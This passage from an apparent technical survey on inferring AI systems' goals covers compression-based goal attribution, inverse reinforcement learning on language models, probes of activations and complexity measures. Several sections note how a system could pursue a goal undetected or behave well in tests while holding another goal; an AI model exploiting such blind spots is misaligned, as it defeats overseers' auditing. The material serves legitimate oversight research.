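*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a method that learns the features and the policies together. It starts from the successor measure M^π, which gives the expected discounted number of times that policy π will take action a′ in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Multiplying this number by the reward for (s′,a′) and summing over all such pairs gives the value of taking action a in state s under π. For the nine-by-nine grid, M^π has 324 × 324 entries, about 105,000, and it is different for every policy.

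To make this manageable, two networks each output a list of d numbers. The forward network F describes where the system will go from a state-action pair under policy π_z, and the backward network B describes how to reach one. The vector z, also of d numbers, stands for a task. Training makes the inner product of F and B approximate the successor measure of π_z, divided by the frequency ρ of each pair in the training data. The policy π_z always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. Given a new reward r, the observer computes

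$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$$

If the approximation is exact, the second formula gives the action values of the policy π_{z_r} under reward r. Because π_{z_r} always takes the action with the highest of these values, it satisfies the condition in the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal for r.

An observer can use these action values to define a soft-optimal policy and compute the probability of each recorded move. A record of 100 moves, with four possible actions at each, requires 400 evaluations of F per reward. If each evaluation takes a million operations, this takes 0.4 seconds at a billion operations per second. The inner products add almost no time. Exact planning is faster on the plain 10 by 10 grid. In the grid with 20 doors, testing the million rewards takes about five days plus the time to train the networks, instead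 of two years.

The code is also valid, as long as sender and receiver both have the trained networks. Whether the networks' parameters should count towards the length of the agent description is a separate question. Planning errors can't make the code's probabilities add up to more than 1, but they usually make the description too long, as with a policy retrained on a frozen adversarial reward.

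### Goals that the features leave out

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs a dimension d at least as large as the number of state-action pairs, which is 324 for the nine-by-nine grid and 419 million for the grid with 20 doors. With fewer dimensions, the action values can have arbitrarily large errors for some rewards.

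The formula for z_r shows why. If d is 100 and there are 324 pairs, at least 224 independent directions of reward give z_r = 0. For these rewards every action has an estimated value of zero, so the policy is random and the description of the behaviour gets no shorter. A system could pursue such a goal perfectly without the observer detecting it. Touati and Ollivier found that in practice their networks preserve long-range behaviour but blur rewards over short distances, so an observer may also be unable to tell which of two neighbouring squares a system is heading for.

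The problem is smaller if rewards may depend on only part of the state. Touati and Ollivier show that B can be trained on that part alone, such as the player's position in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and that the guarantees then hold for every such reward. For goals about position in the grid with 20 doors, 100 dimensions would be enough in principle, one for each square, though F would still have to depend on the doors.

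Touati and Ollivier prove that imperfect training reduces performance by at most an amount proportional to the average approximation error ε. For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 3ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.6 when the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the error is 0.01. If individual action values were wrong by that much, the log-probability of a move could change by up to 12 nats at β = 10. The guarantee is useful for choosing good actions but far too loose for measuring code length.

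Training may also fail to converge. The successor measure depends on the policy, and the policy depends on F, so each update changes the target of the next. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual convergence proof doesn't apply, and whether the method always converges is an open question. After they trained it for 100,000 steps on a problem with only three states and three actions, the policies still had a KL divergence of about 0.01 from the optimal ones, which would add roughly one nat to the description of 100 moves. Exact planning on the same problem would avoid this small loss.

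Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of the fixed policy that produced the training data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. On the three-state problem, its errors fell below 10⁻⁷, measured against its own simpler target. Across ten groups of robot tasks, it performed on average about 1.4 times as well as the original method. In tasks with continuous actions, Zheng and colleagues also train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, which is a drawback for goal attribution. If the data came from the system under study, the policy for every reward would reproduce some of the system's behaviour, so even a wrong goal would seem to compress that behaviour. The observer should therefore collect the training data from another source.

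### How well trained planners plan

Recent tests show that trained planners are far from exact. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of learned features on nine navigation and manipulation tasks. Using ordinary linear regression to turn the reward into a task vector gave average success rates of 13 to 41 per cent, depending on the features.

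The regression causes part of the difficulty. If one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001, so a regression can fit well and still miss the goal. Tu and colleagues adjust the task vector to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, while keeping the vector close to the regression's answer. This raised the range to between 18 and 45 per cent. The adjustment takes just under a second per reward on a graphics processor, so adjusting for a million candidate rewards one at a time would take up to 12 days.

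Adding features doesn't necessarily help. On one maze task, the success rate with ordinary regression fell from 74 per cent with 50 features to 9 per cent with 500. With the adjusted task vectors, it stayed between 80 and 88 per cent with anywhere from 25 to 1,000 features.

These failures matter more to an observer than to someone who wants a robot to do a task, because they depend on the goal. On a task that involves moving two cubes, ordinary regression succeeded 1 to 3 per cent of the time. If a robot reliably moved both cubes into place, a planner this weak would predict its movements badly even when given the correct reward. The observer would then find little or no gain and might wrongly conclude that the robot had no goal.

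### Inferring a goal with a trained planner

An observer can also infer the goal by searching for the task vector z whose policy is closest to the recorded behaviour, measured for instance by KL divergence. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes this search for imitation, with the networks held fixed. The input can be a single demonstration, according to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024). This is inverse reinforcement learning without an inner loop, because each gradient step changes only the d numbers in z and the policy for the new z is already available.

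The vector z can take many more bits to write down than the goal it stands for. At ten bits per number, 100 numbers take 1,000 bits, while naming one square of the nine-by-nine grid takes 6.3. An observer who counted all 1,000 bits would reject nearly every goal when the record is short. The search is more useful as a source of candidate goals. The observer finds the best z, looks for short rewards whose z_r is close to it, and counts only the bits needed to name those rewards.

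The search also covers only the tasks that the networks learned. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes forward-backward training as "pseudo reward-free" because it has to sample task vectors throughout. Touati and Ollivier draw them from a fixed Gaussian distribution and suggest using a distribution based on likely rewards if one is available. For the compression gain, it would be natural to draw rewards with the length-based weights and train on their task vectors, so that the planner is most accurate on the goals with the largest weights in the sum.

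### Checking any reward after exploring once

All these planners need data about how the environment works, and the observer may have to collect it. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) ask how much data is enough. They begin with the feasible set, the set of all rewards for which the observed policy is optimal.

They prove that the number of observations of the system needed to learn this set grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, and even if the observer can ask what the system would do in any state. The set depends on the system's choices in all the states it visits, and the features contain no information about those choices. If the observer already knows the policy, the dependence on the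 number of states disappears.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore give up learning the whole set and measure how far any one reward is from belonging to it. The non-compatibility of a reward r is the return that the system gives up by not acting optimally for r:

$$\bar C(r) = J^{*}(r) - J^{\pi}(r)$$

J* is the best possible expected return, and J^π is the return of the system's own policy. Suppose someone always picks a muffin over a cake or a bowl of bad soup, and her true rewards for them are 1, 0.99 and −1, respectively. A reward function that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at −1 has a non-compatibility of 0.01. One that values the muffin and cake at −1 and the soup at 1 has a non-compatibility of 2. The feasible set excludes both functions, even though the first is nearly right.

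Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without reference to any reward. It can then check as many rewards as the observer likes, with no further exploration. For each one, it estimates J^π from the recorded runs and J* by planning with the exploration data, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In a linear decision process with runs of H steps, the number of exploratory runs needed for accuracy ε with failure probability δ is at most of the order of

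$$\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear, but doubling the length of the runs multiplies the limit by 32. The observer still has to plan once per reward, although the linear structure keeps each plan manageable. Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments, and they consider the linear assumption too strong for many real applications.

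Non-compatibility is not a code length, but the maximum causal entropy model connects the two. Under that model, with runs of fixed length and no discounting, the average code length of a run is the soft value of the starting state minus the system's own return, with both measured in rewards multiplied by β. The soft value is at least βJ* and exceeds it by at most H ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The average code length L(r) of a run, in nats, therefore satisfies

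$$\beta\,\bar C(r) \;\le\; L(r) \;\le\; \beta\,\bar C(r) + H\ln|A|$$

With β = 10, the reward that favours soup needs at least 20 nats to describe a single choice of muffin, so the observer can discard it at once. The nearly correct reward needs 0.74 nats and the true one 0.64, compared with 1.10 for a random guess among three options. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a reward of zero everywhere passes for every policy but compresses nothing. An observer could use CATY-IRL to remove bad candidates, then calculate code lengths for the remaining rewards.

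## Testing named goals and reading internal representations

CATY-IRL still needs a list of candidate rewards and a plan for each one. Some researchers who study language-model agents don't search over rewards. They name one or a few goals, choose an environment where the best policy is easy to compute, and compare the model's actions with that policy. Others look for goals and plans in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

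One reason is the computation that planning requires. A language model's state includes everything it has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, so no planner could list the states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives two further reasons, both problems with relying on behaviour alone. A model that fails at a task may be pursuing the goal but unable to reach it. A model with some other goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

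### Moves towards a known square

The paper's experiments use GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on walled grids with sides of 7 to 15 squares. The model receives the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. A* search, which finds shortest paths by exploring the most promising squares first, supplies the optimal moves. The model ran ten times on each of 300 generated grids.

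The experimenters let the model see every square so that it would not have to remember or infer hidden ones, or decide how much to explore, and so that the observer could use A* instead of solving a POMDP. In early trials, squares stayed hidden until the model came within three squares of them. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked needlessly. They could not tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or from weak pursuit of the goal.

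When the whole grid was visible, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. It fell from 100 per cent in grids without inner walls to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

High accuracy doesn't show that a goal gives the shorter description. In a grid without inner walls, the reflex "if the goal is to the right, move right", with similar rules for the other directions, never makes a mistake. Mazes are a better test because the shortest route often leads away from the goal, but the model was least accurate there. Even in a maze, "keep going and don't turn back" predicts every move along a corridor, so only the moves at junctions can favour the agent description.

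In a maze with one best move per square, 66.6 per cent accuracy corresponds to a code length of 1.45 bits per move if mistakes are spread evenly over the other three moves, compared with 2 bits for random guessing.

In another test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Testing only the stated goal would have revealed little, since 97.2 per cent of the moves were still optimal.

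When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Adding a small reward for the key to the goal description would save about 0.09 bits per run compared with treating the two routes as equally likely. If naming this reward takes 6 bits, the total saving exceeds that after about 70 runs. The experimenters found the attraction because they had placed the key there to test for it.

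### Separating ability from goals

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where R_model is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of random choices, and R_able is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities.

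In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Block heights range from 5 to 10 centimetres, and the model can measure each block any number of times, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. Towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, and towers of the two tallest blocks average 17.5. If a model's measuring ability limits it to an average of 17.0 and its towers average 16.6, its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.0 − 15), or 0.8.

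To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to measure a block. A simulation then adds the errors from this task to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They use similar methods for three harder tasks: dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite distractions and random disturbances, and doing the same with noisy measurements.

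The spring 2025 tests covered eight models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. Most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

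This approach partly addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that behaviour alone cannot identify both the planner and the reward, because the separate tasks provide evidence about the planner. But it assumes that a model uses its abilities at least as fully on the small tasks as on the large one. If the model in the example also failed to use its full ability when measuring, its estimated limit might drop from 17.0 to 16.6 and its score would rise to 1.

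Everitt and colleagues also point out that they test only the goal stated in the prompt. For example, developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, which would discourage it from repeating measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues the stated goal weakly or an unstated goal strongly.

### What the tests cannot distinguish

Without a length penalty, a test of named goals cannot distinguish between goals that fit equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now rather than later. If the mouse has only had one piece available, all three goals predict its moves. A code-length penalty favours the shortest wording until behaviour justifies the extra bits of a longer one, but which wording is shortest depends on the observer's language.

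The paper also considers a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random follows an optimal policy. It would get a perfect score on a test of accuracy, but code length rules out the goal of finding cheese, as it did the reward of zero everywhere.

Compression does not solve the paper's example of two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the observer has to solve a game, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper recommends observing systems in realistic simulations, without trying to measure their goals.

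Even an observer who has correctly identified a system's goal may not be able to predict its behaviour in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the system always chooses what it expects to be best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment, and that the observer can see how well it does. They then ask which actions the observer can rule out after the environment changes.

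In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. It then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier observations but differ on which treatment is now better. The advantage the system expects from the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

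Watching the system in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer doesn't know how the environment has changed, the range goes back to −1 to 1, however much behaviour they have recorded. The same happens if the system's real goal has no known relation to the results the observer measures. Even the exact score has these limits, because they come from missing information rather than a lack of computing power.

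### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Inverse reinforcement learning can find goals that nobody has named, and several groups have applied it to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two small models trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy.

Later methods avoid planning by treating a whole response as one action. The remaining difficulty is adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid this sum by comparing a model before and after training on a reward. They assume that the trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

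$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where β here sets how strongly training kept the model close to its original behaviour. They give a reward network five responses to the same prompt, one from the tuned model and four from the base model, and train it to pick out the tuned one. The probability that a given response is the tuned one is proportional to π_tuned/π_base, which equals exp(R/β)/Z. All five responses have the same Z, so it cancels.

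Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known rewards. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained a new model on each recovered reward, and a judge preferred the new model's answers to those of the original tuned model 46 to 49 per cent of the time. In one comparison, the KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.024 for the new model and 0.046 for the base model, so by this measure the recovered reward accounted for only about half of the change.

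The formula can fit any change in behaviour, because R/β can always be set to the logarithm of π_tuned/π_base, which is an action-matching reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, so an observer can similarly read a reward for every token from the tuned model. A good fit therefore isn't evidence of a goal unless the reward is short. The base model would be a natural device description, and a short reward that predicted most of the change would give a positive compression gain. Beigi and colleagues break their reward into readable features, such as one for padding an answer with unnecessary caveats. However, they need 100 to 500 labelled examples of an unwanted behaviour to identify the features behind it, so they have to know what they are looking for.

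Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their objective is a variational code length, but it encodes only which response in each pair came from the tuned model, which takes at most 1 bit per pair. On a test of helpfulness, their reward identified the tuned response 72.9 per cent of the time, which saves about 0.16 bits per pair if it is equally confident about every pair. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, which Bou and colleagues acknowledge may be too restrictive for complex behaviour.

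They also show why one good fit isn't enough. A model trained on the reward from the first fifth of the data avoided toxic words by producing repetitive or broken text, but models trained on rewards from later rounds, which used more data, didn't produce such text.

### Reading maps and plans from activations

If behaviour leaves several explanations open, a network's activations may help to choose between them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B represents each square of the grid as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1 per cent.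 The hidden-layer probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids, but was poor at locating walls.

The experimenters then planned on the decoded maps. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded one, the model may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken map. The table gives the results in per cent, with a wall density of 0 for an open grid and 1 for a maze:

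| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded grid | Mistakes that are optimal on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | n/a |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance, since a goal placed at random in an open grid makes any given move optimal about half the time. The 88.4 per cent for grids with few walls is well above that, but the figure for mazes is harder to interpret. In five of the six rows, the real grid also accounts for more of the moves than the decoded grid does.

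Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the model had reasoned, this probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, perhaps because the activations then mainly represent the next move.

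A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To check whether the model used the decoded maps, the experimenters replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, so the experiment doesn't establish that the maps guide its moves.

### Sub-goals that can be transplanted

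Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, to program two to four sub-tasks in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose outputs represent the next sub-task. They inserted these outputs into a separate run of the model and asked it what operation was under way. Its answer matched the next sub-task about 60 per cent of the time when the outputs came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90 per cent when they came from three tokens before the sub-task's code began.

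Inserting the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the same operation, in different code, in up to 96 per cent of cases. In another experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, and the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model keeps rereading the goal from the prompt and comparing it with its progress, rather than carrying a stored goal forward.

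The prompts in these experiments stated the sub-tasks. When the model had to infer a rule, such as "give the antonym", from examples, the method described the rule correctly only 36 per cent of the time on average over 39 tasks. A failed readout is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is a good reason not to expect a probe for one network to work on another, but it is weaker evidence against reading activations within a single network, where an observer can match them to known inputs. They also argue that a goal can lie partly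 outside the system. A mouse seeking cheese may represent only "something yellow", and a probe would find only that representation.

### Using internal evidence in the score

Behaviour in a partly observed environment often doesn't determine what a system believes, so the observer has to guess. Probes can replace some of those guesses, but they can't simply be added to the agent description. The map probe has about 3 million weights, which would take 3 million bits at one bit each. Guessing encodes each move in at most 2 bits, so the probe can save no more than 2 bits per move and would need at least 1.5 million moves to offset its own length.

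Giving the network to both sender and receiver without counting its description length doesn't help either. The device description could then consist of running the network, and on average no other code for the network's actions is shorter. No goal could therefore have a positive expected gain, however clearly the activations represented it.

Internal readings are more useful for proposing goals, much as the letter model supplied candidate words in the block-stacking task. Sen Sharma and colleagues' method produces a description in ordinary language, which an observer could turn into a reward and test on behaviour with the usual length penalty. If each reading had an independent 60 per cent chance of naming the right goal, five readings would include it 99 per cent of the time. The observer would then have to compute at most five plans, but would still have to compare the result with a device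 description.

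## Whether the planner's length and running time should count

In the agent descriptions so far, the sender and receiver both already have the planner, so the code length covers only the goal and the actions. An observer could also count the planner's length, its running time, or both. This choice can change the sign of the compression gain.

Description length on its own ignores running time. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A planner that tries every possible plan is a short program, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. If a policy π is optimal for goal U under prior belief ζ, and a planner can compute it, then

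$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c$$

where c is roughly the planner's length and is the same for every goal.

A program made of a planner and a goal also maps inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device if the device class includes all programs. Orseau and colleagues point out that such a class contains an interpreter for every agent. If the planner is 2,000 bits long, the device description is at most about 2,000 bits longer than the agent description, so the gain can't exceed that, however long the record is. If the observer also counts the planner's length in the agent description, the limit drops to about zero, because both descriptions can be the same program. The balloon experiment could give larger gains only because its devices were tables of reflexes, which can't contain a planner.

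One argument for leaving the planner out is that it is the same for every system the observer studies. The balloon experiment also doesn't count the program that tallies reflexes for the device description. Counting a 2,000-bit planner would turn the 9.9-bit gain for the run to the magenta balloon into a loss of about 1,990 bits. If each new maze added another 10 bits of gain, it would take 200 mazes to offset the planner's length.

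### Three lengths for a chess program

Suppose a chess program has 100 bytes of code that checks for checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code that trains a network through self-play, and a trained network of a billion bytes. An observer who counts only the goal gets 100 bytes. The shortest program that reproduces the network's moves is at most about 50,000 bytes long, because a machine could run the training code for a year and then play. But the program that runs during a game takes up a billion bytes.

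Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the same puzzle for AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. Its weights contain hardly any information beyond the training program, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that this measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For anyone else, having the training algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

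### Adding running time to the length

Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that includes the time t(p, x) that program p takes to output x:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big[\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\big]$$

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so a program that is 10 bits longer has a lower total only if it is more than 1,024 times faster. Searching through all 2ⁿ possible answers therefore adds about n bits, roughly the same as writing an n-bit answer into the program.

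A stricter measure adds the running time itself. The table applies both measures to choosing one chess move. It assumes that exhaustive search needs 400 bytes of code in addition to the checkmate test and must examine 10¹²⁰ games, Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible games. Training takes a year at 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Program | Length (bits) | Operations | Length plus log of time | Length plus time |
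|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 4,000 | 10¹²⁰ | 4,399 | 10¹²⁰ |
| Train a network, then play | 400,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 400,085 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Play with the stored network | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |

With Levin's measure, exhaustive search has by far the lowest total, although no computer could run it. Adding the time itself reverses the order. (Exhaustive search plays perfectly and the network doesn't, so an observer who used it to describe the network's play would also need bits for corrections.)

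In the grid with doors, each extra door also doubles the planning time and so adds one bit to Levin's measure. Planning adds 36 bits with 20 doors, 56 with 40 and 116 with 100. At a billion operations per second, planning with 100 doors would take about 10¹⁸ years. Counting the logarithm of the running time therefore does little to exclude planners that nobody could run.

A fixed time limit does exclude them. Finzi and colleagues define a time-bounded description length, which considers only programs that finish within a limit T:

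$$\text{MDL}_T(X) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\big\}$$

Here |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. In one experiment, networks were trained to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple local rule, 64 steps ahead. With little computation, the shortest descriptions came from networks that predicted the final state directly, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the shortest description suddenly became much shorter. A planner could have a similar effect on the compression gain, because it gives a short description of the behaviour only when the time limit is long enough to run it.

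### The speed prior

A mixture code needs a weight for every program, and a speed prior assigns weights that fall with running time. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) base theirs directly on Levin's measure, giving a program of length ℓ(p) that runs for time t the weight 2^(−ℓ(p))/t. They compare it with the original speed prior, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 and which comes from an algorithm that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length up to i runs for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) instructions, so shorter programs get more time. Filan and colleagues prove that this gives each program a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t, up to a constant factor, which counts the program's length twice.

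Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior that doesn't penalize running time, but neither is computable in polynomial time. Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes at most exponential time, and computing the newer one takes at most doubly exponential time. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to compute. For such sequences, the number of prediction errors under either prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length.

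### When devices pay for time and agents don't

Orseau and colleagues noticed a problem with using a speed prior for devices. The device description is penalized for every step of computation, while the agent description can use the Bellman equation with no penalty for time. If every device can also be described as an agent, then everything may look like an agent.

Take a device program that is 100 bits long and runs for 2⁴⁰ steps. An action-matching reward can contain the same program and reward whatever action it outputs. If the observer ignores the reward's running time and the few bits needed to wrap the program, the agent description takes 100 bits. As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the length penalty on rewards, so that a reward's weight becomes 2^(−2ℓ(u)). The table shows the result in bits for each speed prior:

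| Weight of a device | Device length | Gain with the ordinary penalty | Gain with the doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ)/t | 140 | 40 | −60 |
| 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 240 | 140 | 40 |

The doubled penalty removes the false gain for the newer prior but not for Schmidhuber's, which already doubles the length of devices. Even with the newer prior, the penalty fails for short programs that run long. For example, a 30-bit program with the same running time takes 70 bits as a device and 60 as an agent. The penalty also raises a genuine 20-bit goal to 40 bits, regardless of how much planning the goal requires.

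A more direct remedy is to count the time needed to evaluate the reward but not the time needed to plan for it. The action-matching reward then takes 140 bits under the newer prior, the same as the device, and the false gain disappears. A reward for reaching a balloon is quick to evaluate, so its length hardly changes.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence represents a policy as a circuit with memory, which a program writes out in advance. The policy's complexity C is a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithm of the circuit's size, the circuit's memory or depth, the logarithm of the program's running time, and the memory the program uses. For a trained chess network, the circuit's size represents the computation needed to play and the program's running time represents training, so the weights in the sum determine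 how much each adds to C.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g$$

The divergence term measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. If the goal has complexity 100, the divergence is 50, and the simplest policy that does as well has complexity 1,000, then g is 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850. The policy "always go up" scores about zero at best, because it is already very simple. An action-matching reward also gives about zero, because it is as complex as the policy it copies.

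Unlike the compression gain, this score depends on the simplest policy that does as well as the system, so needless complexity doesn't raise it. The right-hand side doesn't count the planner, but C(π′) does if the simplest good policy contains one. The score can therefore be high when good performance requires a lot of computation. Kosoy argues that the intentional stance is informative because the policy has to do some hard work to be optimal.

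She originally thought the definition needed these computational penalties because, with description length alone, the constant c would limit the score, but she later corrected this. The prior ζ₀ is a mixture of computable environments but is not computable, so no program can plan perfectly under it. A simple goal can therefore require ever more complex policies, and g can be arbitrarily large. In this unbounded version, a policy with infinite g must be uncomputable.

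Kosoy lists the difficulty of evaluating g as an open problem, both for an observer who can only query the policy and for one who has its program. For the unbounded version, a theorem by Gregory Chaitin limits what the observer can prove. Every formal system of the kind the theorem covers has a constant, and no proof in that system can show that a particular object's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds it. Finzi and colleagues note that this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits. Since π does as well as itself, a proof that it scores at least g would also prove that its complexity is at least g. An observer could therefore never prove that a particular computer program scores much more than a few thousand bits, even if it does.

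### The length of a learned planner

A forward-backward representation or a chess network can have millions or billions of weights, and storing them at full precision is a very inefficient code. In Blier and Ollivier's example, the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 labelled images in ten classes. Sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits, but the 32-bit weights of an accurate network take more than 428 million. Rounding the weights shortens the code, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the resulting length depends on the precision chosen.

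Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in the same way. They repeat this for each batch, so both end up with the trained network. The early batches take extra bits because the network still predicts poorly. For CIFAR-10, this code took 45,300 bits in total.

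The reflex table in the balloon experiment already works like this, because it learns each reflex as the record goes on. An observer could use a neural network in the same way to get a stronger device description. Large networks predict poorly at first, though. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted better than chance after 1,000 labels but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. On a short record, such a network would make the device description too long and the gain too high. Switching between models during the record reduces this delay.

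For the agent description, the network should learn from solved planning problems, not from the record. The observer can then estimate the planner's length from the training run. For each training example, the observer takes the number of bits needed to encode it when it first appeared and subtracts the number the finished network would need. The sum of these differences is the estimate. Suppose the chess network trains on 10 million positions, and the finished network needs 2 bits to encode a good move. During training, it needs an average of 5 bits per move for the first 10,000 positions, 3.5 for the next 90,000, 2.5 for the next 900,000 and 2.1 for the rest. The estimated length is then about 1.5 million bits.

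The next table compares this estimate with the alternatives. It assumes that the goal takes 800 bits, that the observed player makes 40 moves per game, and that the agent description saves one bit per move compared with the best device description.

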